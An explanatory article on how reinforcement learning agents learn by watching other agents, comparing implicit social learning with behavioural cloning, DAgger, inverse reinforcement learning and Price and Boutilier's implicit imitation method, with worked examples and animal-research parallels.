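# How AI agents learn by watching other agents, without demonstrations or shared policies

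## What does it mean for an AI agent to learn by watching others?

Social learning is learning by observing or interacting with other agents. People and many animals do it all the time. Artificial agents seldom do it unless their designers set up the training with that in mind.

Ye, Tao and Jaques (2025), in *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning*, give the example of an office robot that handles the rubbish. At first the robot doesn't know how the office sorts its waste or where the bins are. It could learn by trial and error, putting many things in the wrong bin along the way, or it could watch where the staff throw theirs. If it watches, it sees people going about their own business in a room it shares with them. Nobody has recorded demonstrations for it, and nobody slows down or points to help it.

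This kind of learning is called implicit social learning. The robot is the observer, and an expert is anyone who already does the task well, whether or not they mean to teach. It differs from behavioural cloning, in which engineers train a system to reproduce recorded expert actions.

### Agents, rewards and a locked door

An agent is anything that takes in observations of its surroundings and chooses actions, such as a robot or a program that plays a game. Its policy is the rule by which it chooses. Reinforcement learning improves the policy by trial and error: the agent acts, the environment returns a number called the reward, and training adjusts the policy so that the agent collects more of it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes one turn of the loop as

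$$S_t \to A_t \to (R_{t+1}, S_{t+1})$$

At step $t$, the environment is in state $S_t$ and the agent takes action $A_t$. The agent then receives a reward, and the environment moves to a new state. An episode is a sequence of these steps that runs to a natural end, such as a robot reaching its goal or falling over. In the relevant work, the policy is usually a neural network, and training changes its weights.

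Multi-agent reinforcement learning studies several agents learning in one environment, and the MIT Press textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) covers the field. *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ndousse, Eck and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example in which an agent must pick up a key and use it to get through a door to reach a goal. Keys are unlimited, and the door closes behind each agent that passes, so an expert cannot make the task easier for others by doing it first. The notation below is for one observer $N$ and one expert $E$.

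- $s_t$ is the full state: the positions of both agents, the keys, the door and the goal.
- $o^N_t$ and $o^E_t$ are the observations, the part of the state that each agent sees.
- $a^N_t$ and $a^E_t$ are the actions, which the agents choose at the same moment.
- $r^N_t$ and $r^E_t$ are the rewards. Each agent gets a reward for reaching the goal itself and 0 the rest of the time.

The next state depends on what both agents do, $s_{t+1} \sim \mathcal{T}(s_t, a^N_t, a^E_t)$, but each agent $i$ looks after only its own expected total,

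$$J(\pi^i) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r^i_{t+1}\right]$$

where $\pi^i$ is its policy and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Two features of the example recur throughout the research. First, the reward is sparse, arriving only after a long correct sequence of actions. If a single route of ten moves leads to the goal and each step offers four moves, an agent that moves at random has about one chance in a million of taking that route on a given attempt. Second, the environment is partially observable. The observer has only $o^N_t$, never $s_t$, so the expert may be behind a wall when it picks up the key. A single observation is then not enough to act on, so the agent needs some memory of what it saw earlier.

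Partial observability makes the problem harder, but it is also a large part of why watching other agents helps. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (Google DeepMind, 2022) explains that if an agent sees the whole state, and the expert's behaviour does not affect the agent's reward, the expert adds nothing because the state already contains everything that determines the reward. Strictly, this argument covers agents that keep a separate table entry for every state. A neural network groups states together, which leaves some room for an expert to matter. *Observational Learning by Reinforcement Learning* (Borsa, Munos and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment consistent with this argument. The observer saw a map of two rooms from above, with a goal in one of eight corners. It ended up equally good with or without an expert in the rooms when the map showed the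 goal, but did clearly better with an expert when the goal was hidden.

### The conditions, and who relaxes them

Ndousse and colleagues and Borsa and colleagues describe nearly the same situation, and five conditions mark it out.

The observer and the expert share an environment, and the observer can sometimes see the expert. Their rewards are separate, so the observer gains nothing when the expert reaches the goal. The observer has no access to the expert's actions, observations or parameters (the numbers inside its network). In the key-and-door example, the observer can see that the door has opened, but not the command that opened it. Its view also doesn't label the expert as an agent, so the expert looks like any other moving part of the environment.

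The expert pursues its own reward and has no duty to teach. Similarly, adult chimpanzees rarely correct or encourage young ones learning from them to crack palm nuts with stones, which can take up to four years, according to *Demonstration and Pantomime in the Evolution of Teaching*. The observer gets no reward just for copying, and it can ignore the expert or stop following one whose example leads to low reward.

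Agents in a shared environment can also benefit from one another without learning anything, and experiments have to rule this out. In the key example, the closing door rules it out. Ye and colleagues faced a harder case, because agents in their game can use a crafting table that another player has built. They kept the expert in the world in every comparison and, when they wanted it "removed", only hid it from the observer's view, so the tables were always available.

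Few experiments strictly meet all these conditions. In the work of Borsa and colleagues, the expert knew where the goal was and the observer did not, so an observer that followed the expert may have learned only the goal's current location and no skill. Ndousse and colleagues removed this privileged information, so their experts differed from the observers only in ability. But they gave every agent a colour that shifted from red towards blue as it collected rewards and went back to red after a penalty. Observers could therefore see which agents were doing well, information that most real settings don't provide.

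*Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission* (Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues, 2023), the published version of the DeepMind study, again used privileged experts, which are hard-coded bots that receive the correct order in which to visit a set of goals. The study also trained the observer's network to predict the other player's position. This extra objective, called an auxiliary loss, uses information that the observer would not normally have. The position was only a training target and never an input, so the finished agent does not need it. Ye and colleagues' game has a setting that shows an observer the health, possessions and facing direction of any player in view.

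Privileged experts seem to be the most serious of these departures for the question of whether skill can pass from one agent to another. The auxiliary loss helps with training but doesn't compromise the final test.

### Over the course of training, or within one episode

Suppose engineers retrain the office robot's network every night on the day's events. After a month, the robot sorts correctly even at weekends, when the building is empty. This is training-time social learning, because watching the staff has changed the network's weights.

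Now suppose that they freeze the weights and send the robot to another office with different rules. By mid-morning it has watched a few people use the bins and sorts as they do, and it continues after they leave for lunch. In this within-episode social learning, the network's memory holds the new behaviour, which in most experiments vanishes when the episode ends. The robot normally acquires the ability to learn this way over many earlier training episodes in which watching others increased its reward. Ndousse and colleagues therefore tested two separate hypotheses: that social learning lets agents discover complex behaviour they would be unlikely to find alone, and that it lets them adapt on the spot to an unfamiliar environment.

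An agent that memorised a fixed route during training may seem to have learned from the expert in front of it, because it walks straight to the right places. Bhoopchand and colleagues guarded against this mistake by testing their agents on tasks not used in training, with humans instead of bots giving the demonstrations.

An agent can also use an expert within an episode and retain nothing. The observer agents trained by Borsa and colleagues learned to seek out the expert, get as close as possible and follow it to the goal. This worked immediately in a new environment of nine rooms. Without the expert, though, the agent went only to goals it could already see, and otherwise waited in its starting room for an expert to appear. It had learned to follow, but had not retained the layout of the rooms it followed the expert through. A higher score while an expert is present is therefore weak evidence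 of learning in the fuller sense, and the observer's behaviour after the expert has gone is more informative.

### Kinds of copying in animal research

Animal behaviour researchers have studied a related question for decades: when one animal comes to behave like another, what has it learned? Whiten and van de Waal (2018), in *The pervasive role of social learning in primate lifetime development*, use a broad definition of social learning, which includes any learning influenced by observing or interacting with another animal or its products. Several different processes meet this definition.

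In imitation, the observer copies the form of another's movements. In emulation, it reproduces the result using its own method. In local enhancement, another's activity draws the observer's attention to a place, while in stimulus enhancement it draws attention to an object. Subiaul (2016), in *What's Special about Human Imitation?*, adds that after enhancement, the observer learns by chance or by trial and error.

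The office robot could improve in any of these ways. It might copy the arm movement a person uses to drop a bottle into the green bin. It might get the bottle into the green bin with a gripper that moves nothing like an arm. Or it might only move towards the bins because people gather there, and then work out the sorting by itself. In each case it would score higher with staff around than without, and anyone comparing the two scores would say it had learned from others.

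In a field experiment described by Whiten and van de Waal, researchers gave groups of wild vervet monkeys two boxes of maize, one pink and one blue, with one colour made too bitter to eat. Once the adults had learned to avoid it, the researchers stopped adding the bitter substance and waited for that season's infants to start eating solid food. Of 27 infants, 26 took the colour their group preferred. The other infant's mother ranked so low that she had been eating from the other box, and her infant ate what she ate. The infants clearly learned socially, but they need not have copied any movements, because feeding wherever their mothers fed would have been enough. A second experiment comes closer to showing imitation. Mothers cleaned sandy grapes in four different ways, and infants tended to use their own mother's technique, although all four produce a clean grape.

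Haldar, Hernández Sánchez and colleagues (2025) point out in *Third-party imitation is not restricted to humans* that tasks with objects often cannot separate these processes. They therefore used actions that involve no object, such as lifting a leg or spinning round. Six blue-throated macaws watched a trained macaw respond to an experimenter's hand signals, while five others saw only the signals. The watchers learned 4.2 of the five actions on average, though the researchers left out a seventh watcher that learned none. The birds without a model learned 2.2 on average, just from being rewarded for correct responses.

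Some apparent copying may not require a specialized learning mechanism. *Social learning through associative processes* explains both forms of enhancement, as well as emulation, through ordinary associative learning. An animal that already values the company of others can come to value the objects and places near them through association.

The distinctions are hard to apply to artificial agents because most of the experiments involve navigation. When the task is to reach a place, following an expert closely and being drawn to its location produce much the same behaviour. The difference can still show later, as Keßler, Bautista-Salinero and colleagues (2026) found in simulations on a ten-by-ten grid, reported in *Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference*. Their learners spent ten episodes alongside an expert and ten without it, using one of two simple rules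 that they relate to imitation and local enhancement. "Decision biasing" pulls the learner's next step towards the expert's last observed position. "Value shaping" raises the learner's estimate of an action's value in a given state whenever the expert takes that action there.

While the expert was present, both value shapers and decision-biased learners beat the best solitary learner. After it left, the value shapers' performance held steady. Decision-biased learners without an internal model of the grid fell below comparable solitary learners, whereas those with one kept improving and finished ahead of the value shapers. So how an agent copies, and what else it learns while copying, affects how well it performs once the expert is gone. But Keßler and colleagues built the copying in and let their learners read the expert's states or actions directly, so they did not test whether copying would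 arise by itself.

### Why anyone wants agents that can do this

Learning by watching others is attractive mainly because it can reduce how much an agent has to explore on its own. An agent can fail a million times in a grid world and use only computing time, but a few failures on a road or in a warehouse can do serious harm. Many of the places where people would like to use robots also already have people who know what to do. Ndousse and colleagues give the examples of driving and robotics, where experts are plentiful and individual exploration can be unsafe.

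A developer could record those experts and train an agent on the recordings, but would have to decide which tasks matter, find people who are good at them, equip them with instruments and collect the data. Bhoopchand and colleagues observe that for building sites and private homes, such data is costly, the tasks vary and privacy is especially important. An agent that learned by watching could skip most of that work. It could also adapt to changes, such as when the office moves its bins.

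However, not all the people and machines nearby are worth watching. At a 2022 conference session, Natasha Jaques, a co-author of both the Ndousse and the Ye papers, said that a self-driving car has to learn that some of the drivers around it are bad and that it should not copy them all, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *AI provides new insights into social learning*.

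## How does learning by watching differ from behavioural cloning?

When a car learns by behavioural cloning, engineers choose the drivers and the car's only objective is to match the recordings, so it doesn't have to work out which drivers are bad. An implicit social learner is trained to maximise its own reward, so it copies an expert only as far as copying increases that reward. Unlike the car, it isn't given the expert's actions.

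### From recordings to a policy

To clone the office robot's job, an engineer could steer the robot by remote control for a few days. At each step a computer would store a pair: the robot's camera image $o$ and the command $a$ that the engineer sent. The pairs make up a dataset $\mathcal{D}$. A neural network with weights $\theta$ takes in an image and gives each possible command a probability, and training adjusts the weights to minimise

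$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(o,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\log \pi_\theta(a \mid o)\right]$$

The loss is low when the network gives high probability to the commands the engineer actually sent. A command with probability 0.9 contributes about 0.1 to the average, and one with probability 0.1 contributes about 2.3. The formula includes no reward, and the robot doesn't have to try anything while it trains. The same supervised procedure trains networks to label photographs.

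### Why small errors compound

A robot's next camera image depends on its last command, whereas a network that labels photographs gets the same next photograph even if it mislabels the last one. If the clone stops a little short of the bin, it gets a view that the recordings don't contain, because the engineer never stopped short. Its next command is then more likely to be wrong, which takes it further from anything in the recordings.

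Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting cost can grow with the square of the episode's length. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, write the bound as

$$C(\pi) \le C(\pi^E) + T^2\epsilon$$

Here $T$ is the number of steps, $\pi^E$ is the expert's policy, and $C$ is the expected total cost of an episode in which each step costs between 0 and 1. The error rate $\epsilon$ is the probability that the clone's action differs from the expert's, averaged over the situations the expert visits. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $T = 100$, the extra cost can reach $100^2 \times 0.001 = 10$. If errors did not compound, it would be at most $100 \times 0.001 = 0.1$.

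Some tasks reach the bound. An average error of 0.001 over 100 steps could mean a 10 per cent chance of a mistake at the first step and none later. If the agent can never recover from that mistake, each of the 100 steps has a cost of 1, so the expected total is 10. Errors spread evenly over the episode do less damage, but still far more than 0.1. Ross and colleagues cite a sequence-prediction example in which one slip makes every later output wrong until another slip reverses it. With the same numbers, their formula gives about 4.7 mistakes.

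An expert who is willing to correct the learner can remove much of the problem. In Ross and colleagues' DAgger method, the learner acts, the expert labels the right action for each state it reaches, and the learner then trains on all the labels collected. The performance gap between learner and expert now grows roughly as $uT\epsilon$, where $u$ is the most that a single wrong action can add to the gap if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When the expert can recover within a few steps, $u$ is small and the gap grows linearly with $T$. When a mistake is irreversible, $u$ can be as large as $T$, which makes the growth quadratic again.

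The same idea helps language-model agents, which can also go wrong early in a long task and never recover. In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) trained small models to repair software. A larger teacher model labelled every turn and took over some turns at random, less often as training went on. The student with 4 billion parameters solved 27.3 per cent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test built from real software issues, and the one with 8 billion solved 29.8 per cent. These scores were 3.9 and 3.6 percentage points higher than those from the best alternative training method tested.

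An implicit social learner learns by reinforcement in the environment where it acts, so it also trains in the situations that its own mistakes lead to, and nobody has to label the right action for it. But labels would give it the right action at every step, while a sparse reward may give it no information for thousands of episodes.

Later theory suggests that cloning can handle long episodes better than the quadratic bound implies. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra proved that with the logarithmic loss above, a clone does not necessarily need more recorded episodes when the episodes are longer. Their result for deterministic experts assumes that the network can represent the expert's policy, that it uses the same weights at every step, and that the total reward stays within a fixed range. In their tests with a simulated walker, the gap between clone and expert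 was no larger at 500 steps than at 50. This is compatible with the older bound, which limits how large that gap can be at a given error rate, while the new result concerns how much data it takes to make the gap small.

Outside those conditions, a clone's error can grow faster than quadratically with the length of the task. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) studies actions that can take any value in a range, such as motor forces. It proves that the error of a smooth, deterministic clone can grow exponentially, even in systems where disturbances die out on their own. In the paper's simulations, policies that commit to several actions at a time did much better.

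Imperfect experts cause a similar problem. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, considered a learner that has recordings of an expert who slips at random. The learner's goal is to perform as well as the expert would without slipping. The data it needs can grow exponentially with episode length. An expert who slips on 5 per cent of steps completes 100 steps without a slip only about once in 170 episodes, which suggests why. If the learner can ask the same noisy expert what to do in states the learner itself reaches, the data needed grows only polynomially.

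### Other ways to learn from an expert

In learning from observation, the learner sees a sequence of states, such as joint positions or video frames, but not the expert's actions. It must work out which actions would produce those states. *Learning from Observation* (Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) surveys the field. In one family of methods, the learner tries out actions and trains a model to predict which action leads from one state to the next. It then uses the model to fill in the expert's missing actions and applies behavioural cloning to the result, so it has the same problem of compounding errors.

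Another family of methods trains a second network, called a discriminator, to tell the learner's state transitions from the expert's, and rewards the learner for transitions that the discriminator classifies as the expert's. Matching the states alone isn't enough, because a learner that circles anticlockwise visits the same places as an expert that circles clockwise.

This is the explicit method whose data most resembles that of implicit social learning, but a developer still collects the expert's trajectories and the objective is still imitation. In their survey, Burnwal and colleagues list open problems that suggest the field is some way from a robot that learns by looking around. Many methods need someone to trim the irrelevant parts of a video or can handle only small changes in camera angle, and large pretrained robot models still need actions in their training data. They also criticise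 the usual measure of success, the learner's total reward, because a learner can earn the same reward as the expert while behaving quite differently.

Third-person imitation handles the difference between the expert's viewpoint and the learner's. A robot watching a person sees an arm from across the room, while the robot's camera shows its own gripper. Some methods translate the expert's states into the learner's view, and others look for features that stay the same in both. They often need extra data to line up the two views, such as footage of one demonstration from several synchronised cameras. Ndousse and colleagues trained observers that also saw other agents from the outside, but had no curated set of trajectories.

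In inverse reinforcement learning, the learner infers a reward function that would explain the expert's behaviour, then trains on it with ordinary reinforcement learning. It therefore needs access to the environment as well as demonstrations. Many reward functions can explain the same behaviour, so the inference is ambiguous. An implicit social learner already gets a reward from the environment, so it doesn't need to infer a reward function.

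Policy distillation requires much closer access to the expert. The teacher is usually a neural network, and the student trains to match the probability it gives each action. These probabilities contain more information than a record of the action the teacher took. In on-policy distillation, the student makes its own attempts and the teacher evaluates each step. Li and colleagues point out that on-policy distillation is impossible with closed language models whose output probabilities are unavailable.

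Agents can also share their experience directly. Christianos, Schäfer and Albrecht, in *Shared Experience Actor-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained each agent on the observations, actions and rewards of all the others as well as its own. When agent $i$ learns from an action that agent $k$ took, the method multiplies the update by

$$\frac{\pi^i(a^k \mid o^k)}{\pi^k(a^k \mid o^k)}$$

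which corrects for the fact that a different policy chose the action. Sharing cut the number of training steps by up to 70 per cent. In the hardest simulated warehouse, the agents ended with returns about 70 per cent higher than agents that learned independently, and about 160 per cent higher than agents that shared a single network. An agent can profit here from a delivery at the far end of the warehouse that it never saw, so this is a pooling of memories and involves no watching. When agents share one network's parameters, they don't even need to pass anything on, because any improvement reaches all of them at once.

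One-shot imitation produces agents whose abilities are closest to those produced by within-episode social learning. Engineers collect several demonstrations of each of many tasks. During training, the network receives one demonstration as an input and learns by cloning to reproduce the actions in another demonstration of the same task. After training, it can attempt a new task from a single demonstration with its weights fixed. One-shot imitation and implicit social learning can therefore both produce agents that adapt after training, but one-shot imitation relies on a large curated dataset rather than the learner's own reward.

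In the table, adaptation means picking up new behaviour from others after training, with no further changes to the weights.

| Route | What the learner receives | Who chooses the expert | Does the objective force copying? | Adaptation after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | Recorded observations and actions | Developer | Yes | No, unless the recordings taught it to |
| Learning from observation | Recorded states or video, without actions | Developer | Yes, of states instead of actions | Usually none |
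| Third-person imitation | Recordings from an outside viewpoint, often with extra data to align the views | Developer | Yes, once the views match | Usually none |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | Demonstrations and access to the environment | Developer | Indirectly, through the inferred reward | Usually none |
| Policy distillation | The teacher's action probabilities | Developer | Yes | Only if the teacher's policy could already adapt |
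| Shared experience | Other agents' observations, actions and rewards | Nobody, as every agent contributes | No, rewards decide which actions to reinforce | None from sharing itself |
| Shared parameters | The same network as the other agents | Nobody | Not applicable, as there is one policy | None from sharing itself |
| One-shot imitation | Sets of demonstrations in training, then one new demonstration | Developer, then whoever supplies the new demonstration | Yes | Yes |
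| Implicit social learning | Its own observations, in which others may appear, and its own reward | The learner, among the agents present | No | Yes, if training has produced the ability |

### The imitation gap

Cloning can fail even with unlimited, flawless recordings if the expert acts on information the learner can't see. Developers often use such experts on purpose. In a simulator, for example, a planner with a full map can easily supply correct actions, although the finished robot will have only its camera.

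In *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, Weihs, Jain and colleagues use the term "imitation gap" for the resulting difference between the expert's policy and the clone's. One of their examples has four doors. The first hides a reward of 1 but opens only with a fixed code the agent doesn't know. The other three are unlocked. One of them, chosen at random in each episode, hides a reward of 2, and the other two each hide a penalty of 2.

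The expert knows where the 2 is and goes straight to it. Over many recordings, it opens each unlocked door equally often, and the learner can't see anything that explains the choice. The clone therefore picks an unlocked door at random and earns $(2 - 2 - 2)/3 = -2/3$ on average. An agent that ignored the expert and found the code by trial and error would earn 1.

Weihs and colleagues show that this averaging is general. The best possible clone follows

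$$\pi^{\text{clone}}(a \mid o) = \mathbb{E}\left[\pi^E(a \mid s) \mid o\right]$$

which is the expert's policy averaged over all the states $s$ that look the same to the learner. More data brings the clone closer to this average and no closer to the expert. In a second example, an agent starts in the middle of a corridor with a goal at one end, and it can see only one cell ahead. The expert sees the goal and walks to it. The clone steps left or right with equal probability until it comes within sight of an end. If each end is ten cells away, the clone takes 91 steps on average to reach the goal. Simply walking to one end, and turning back if the goal isn't there, takes 19.

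Reinforcement learning after cloning can close the gap in some tasks, but in the room with four doors cloning makes it harder, because the agent has learned to avoid the locked door and would have to unlearn that before it could find the code by chance. Weihs and colleagues therefore use imitation and reinforcement learning at the same time. An auxiliary network is trained to predict the teacher's actions from the student's observations. The student mostly imitates where those predictions are accurate and mostly learns from reward elsewhere. *RAIL* (2026) instead changes the teacher, which may act only on information that the student can also obtain.

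The gap also affects models that answer questions about images. *Look Before You LEAP* (2026) examines student models that learn from a teacher with a better view, such as a close-up of the relevant part of the picture. The students can copy the teacher's answers, but the answers don't show them how to get that view. Four published models of this kind, each with 4 billion parameters, wrongly answered "yes" more often than the model they started from. On one test, their false-alarm rates were 7.7 to 14.3 percentage points higher.

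An expert's privileged information can help an observer that is present while the expert acts. Suppose an observer is in the room with the four doors, and the reward remains available after the expert has taken it. The observer can wait, see which door the expert opens and use the same one, for a reward of 2. The clone can't do this because its expert exists only in the recordings. An expert that is unsuitable for cloning can therefore be very useful to an observer, as the experts in the experiments by Borsa and colleagues were.

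### When explicit imitation is the better choice

If a developer can get good action data from an expert that sees what the learner will see, cloning is usually simpler and needs fewer samples. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the learner not having to explore, which also tends to make training more stable. Some skills are much easier to demonstrate than to express as a reward. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives the example of how firmly to grasp a wet cup, and reports that learning from human demonstrations has solved tasks that the reinforcement learning methods in the same comparison could not.

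Imitating an expert can be worthwhile even when the expert has information the learner lacks. Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025) note in *To Distill or Decide?* that distilling such an expert takes less computation than reinforcement learning without the hidden information, because it separates learning to see from learning to act. An implicit social learner has to learn both at once, guided only by its reward, and must practise where experts are at work. There seems to be little reason to choose implicit social learning for a fixed task with plentiful recordings.

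The case for learning by watching is stronger when nobody can record the expert's actions, when the task will change after training, or when the expert is good but not optimal. Pure cloning penalises every departure from the expert's behaviour, even an improvement. The observers that Ndousse and colleagues trained eventually outperformed their experts and coped with new environments in which imitation learners did poorly.

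### Where the border blurs

Many experiments on implicit social learning, including those by Borsa and colleagues, use a scripted expert, which is a program written to walk to the goal and placed where the observer will train. The observer doesn't have to copy the expert, but the designer has still picked the task, supplied a competent expert and arranged for it to perform repeatedly, which is much of the work of building a demonstration set. Success in such an experiment shows that an agent can learn by watching, but it is weaker evidence that an agent could learn from whoever happens to be nearby.

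Other systems also start from recordings but are closer to social learning than behavioural cloning is. Guo, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *Hybrid Reinforcement Learning with Expert State Sequences*, gave their agents recorded expert states without actions. The agents inferred the missing actions and trained both to clone them and to collect reward, so reward could outweigh copying. In a simulated taxi task and a set of Atari games, they learned faster than agents that used reward alone, and the method tolerated noise in the expert's sequences.

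Ndousse and colleagues describe a driving system from 2018 that is harder to classify. Its cars copied the human drivers around them when they were very uncertain what to do. The experts were live, on the same road and not trying to teach, which fits implicit social learning. However, the designers built in the copying and assumed access to the other cars' states and policies. For the question of whether agents can come to learn from others by themselves, the built-in copying matters more than the live experts, because the cars didn't have to learn to copy.

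## What can an observer extract from behaviour it only sees?

Designers who build copying into a system, as they did with those cars, must decide what the observer should learn from the behaviour it sees. Suppose the office robot watches someone carry a bottle past two bins and drop it into a third. The robot could learn how the world works, for instance that pushing the third bin's lid opens it. It could learn that this bin is a valuable place to take a bottle. Or it could infer what the person wanted, which would help explain why they ignored the other two bins. Methods differ in which of these they extract and in how much of the expert's behaviour the observer has to see.

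### How the world works

Price and Boutilier's *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning through Implicit Imitation* (2003) works out the mathematics of an observer that learns from an expert's movements without seeing its actions. Often the observer can't deduce the actions either. Their earlier conference paper, *Implicit Imitation in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of an expert on a noisy grid that tries to go north but slips east, while the observer sees only the step east.

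The observer starts by counting the expert's transitions between states. If the expert has left state $s$ ten times and nine of those moves led to $s'$, the observer estimates the probability of that transition, $\hat P^E(s' \mid s)$, as 0.9. It also keeps a model of where its own actions lead, $\hat P^N(s' \mid s, a)$, based on its own attempts.

It needs these models to estimate $V(s)$, the discounted total reward it can expect from state $s$ onwards. An ordinary agent that learns a model of its environment does this with the Bellman backup, which recomputes a state's value from the values of the states that can follow it:

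$$V(s) \leftarrow R^N(s) + \gamma \max_{a} \sum_{s'} \hat P^N(s' \mid s, a)\, V(s')$$

Here $R^N(s)$ is the observer's reward for being in $s$. The sum is the average value of the next state if the agent takes action $a$, and the maximum picks the best action. Price and Boutilier add one more option, which is to do whatever the expert does:

$$V(s) \leftarrow R^N(s) + \gamma \max\left\{ \max_{a} \sum_{s'} \hat P^N(s' \mid s, a)\, V(s'),\ \sum_{s'} \hat P^E(s' \mid s)\, V(s') \right\}$$

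If the observer can do everything the expert can, the expert's unknown action is one the observer could also take. The extra term is therefore redundant once the observer has learned what its own actions do, but it can make a large difference early in learning.

Suppose $s$ gives no reward itself and leads either to a good state with value 10 or to a bad one with value 0, with $\gamma = 0.9$. The observer has never tried anything in $s$, so its own model treats every action as equally likely to lead to either state. The ordinary backup gives $0.9 \times (0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 0) = 4.5$. But the observer has seen the expert reach the good state nine times in ten, so the extra term raises the value of $s$ to $0.9 \times (0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times 0) = 8.1$. The increase also spreads to earlier states, so the observer heads for $s$ before it knows which action to take there. For example,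 the value of a state that gives no reward and leads straight to $s$ rises from 4.05 to 7.29.

Once there, the observer tries to identify the expert's action by choosing the one whose estimated outcomes are most like the expert's. It compares them using Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Its early estimates are poor and may lead it to choose the wrong action, so the method relies on some random exploration to correct them.

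The equation combines the expert's movements with the observer's reward, so the two agents don't need the same goal. If the observer's values for the two successor states were swapped, the expert's term would be only $0.9 \times (0.1 \times 10) = 0.9$. This is less than 4.5, so taking the maximum would leave the value of $s$ at 4.5.

The expert's term is often more accurate early on. An observer with four actions divides its visits to a state among all four, while every sighting of the expert there improves a single estimate. But if the expert rarely visits a state, the estimate is based on little more than the observer's initial guess, and taking a maximum favours overestimates. The observer therefore subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation from each option's estimated value, and uses the option with the higher resulting "cautious value". Suppose the expert's option is worth 8.1 with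 a standard deviation of 1, and the observer's best action is worth 6 with a standard deviation of 0.2. If the observer subtracts five standard deviations, the cautious values are 3.1 and 5, so it relies on its own experience.

Price and Boutilier tested this on a ten-by-ten grid designed to mislead the observer. They placed islands worth 5 in the middle, behind obstacles that no agent could cross, and a goal worth 1 in the far corner. The expert walked round the outside, so the observer never saw evidence against its initial guess that the expert could step diagonally onto an island. Without the confidence test, the observer consistently got stuck near the islands. With a margin of five standard deviations, it got away from them and did only slightly worse than an agent with no expert.

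Their other experiments also used small grids and compared the observer with an otherwise similar agent that learned alone. In a maze with 286 obstacles and a winding 133-step solution, the observer learned a reliable route in about 20,000 steps. The lone agent took about 200,000 and never reached the goal in the first 20,000. The gap was smaller on an open grid. It grew when the researchers added 69 per cent more cells, and shrank but did not disappear when they raised the noise in the agents' moves from 10 to 40 per cent.

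In another maze, the expert had a different goal and took a shortcut that the observer had not discovered. Cells beside the shortcut sent any agent that touched them back to the start, so both the observer and the lone agent first settled on a longer, safer route. The observer learned a value for the far end of the shortcut from that route, and it saw from the expert's movements that the near end led there. It then learned to use the shortcut and reached its goal nearly twice as often as before. When two experts each covered part of a route, the observer used whichever looked better in each state and explored the rest itself.

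### When the expert can do things the observer cannot

If the observer can't reproduce one of the expert's moves, the extra term gives the state where the expert makes that move a value that none of the observer's actions can achieve. The observer then keeps returning to that state. The confidence test doesn't prevent this, because the observer may be right about what the expert does there.

Price and Boutilier solve this with a feasibility test. In each state, the observer compares the expert's outcomes with those of each of its own actions. If the expert's outcomes differ significantly from all of these, the observer drops the extra term for that state. Until it has enough data to compare, it assumes that it can do what the expert does. Because the state's value is inflated, the observer keeps returning to it and collects the missing data.

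One experiment used an expert that could move in the four compass directions and observers that could move only north, south, north-east and south-west. To go one cell east, an observer had to go north-east and then south. The observer with the feasibility test reached its best possible performance well before the lone agent did. The observer without it had some early success but kept getting stuck trying to copy impossible moves, and the lone agent overtook it.

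Dropping the term can also remove useful guidance. The high values that had spread back along the expert's path may now stop at the impossible move, leaving the observer no reason to explore beyond it. So Price and Boutilier added "k-step repair", in which the observer first checks whether it already knows a detour of at most $k$ steps that rejoins the expert's path. If not, it searches for one with a limited number of random walks from that state, and gives up only when those fail.

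The test of repair used a river three cells wide, with a penalty of 0.2 for each step through it and a goal worth 1 on the other side. The expert crossed by moving east, which the observer could not do. An observer with only the feasibility test followed the expert into the river, found that it couldn't copy the crossing, and avoided the river from then on. The observer with repair kept searching despite the penalties until it found a way across, and then quickly learned the best route. The lone agent found the goal only once in ten runs. Such persistence does little harm in a grid world, but it would be impractical for a robot that damaged itself on every failed crossing.

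### What the method assumes

The observer in these experiments always sees the expert's exact state and knows how that state corresponds to its own. It also knows its reward for every state, including those it has never visited. Neither agent's actions affect what the other can do or what reward it receives. The office robot would have to know in advance that putting a bottle in the right bin earns a reward, and be unsure only how to get it there. Price and Boutilier defend assuming a known reward by arguing that a designer can often specify success more easily than the way to achieve it.

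Price and Boutilier's observer sees the whole state, but their results are compatible with the DeepMind argument that an expert adds nothing for such an agent. That argument concerns what an agent needs to see to choose well, whereas Price and Boutilier study how quickly it learns. They agree that an agent gains nothing from watching if it already knows how its world works and can compute the best policy. Their observer doesn't know how its world works, and its learning rule treats the expert's moves as data. An ordinary reinforcement learner with a table of values would ignore those moves, because it updates the table only from its own actions. The experiments therefore show how much useful information an expert's movements contain, but not that an agent would learn to use it without a rule designed for the purpose.

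Tables also become impractical when there are many states. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning*, adapted the approach to neural networks, with recorded expert states in place of a live expert. For each recorded transition, the observer finds the most similar transition in its own experience and assumes that the expert took the same action. It then trains on a mixture of two losses,

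$$L = \Phi L^E + (1 - \Phi) L^N$$

where $L^N$ comes from the observer's own move and $L^E$ from what the expert did in a similar state. The weight $\Phi$ lies between 0 and 1. It is high when the expert's action looks better than the observer's, the observer has trained often enough in that region to judge, and the guess about the expert's action is reliable.

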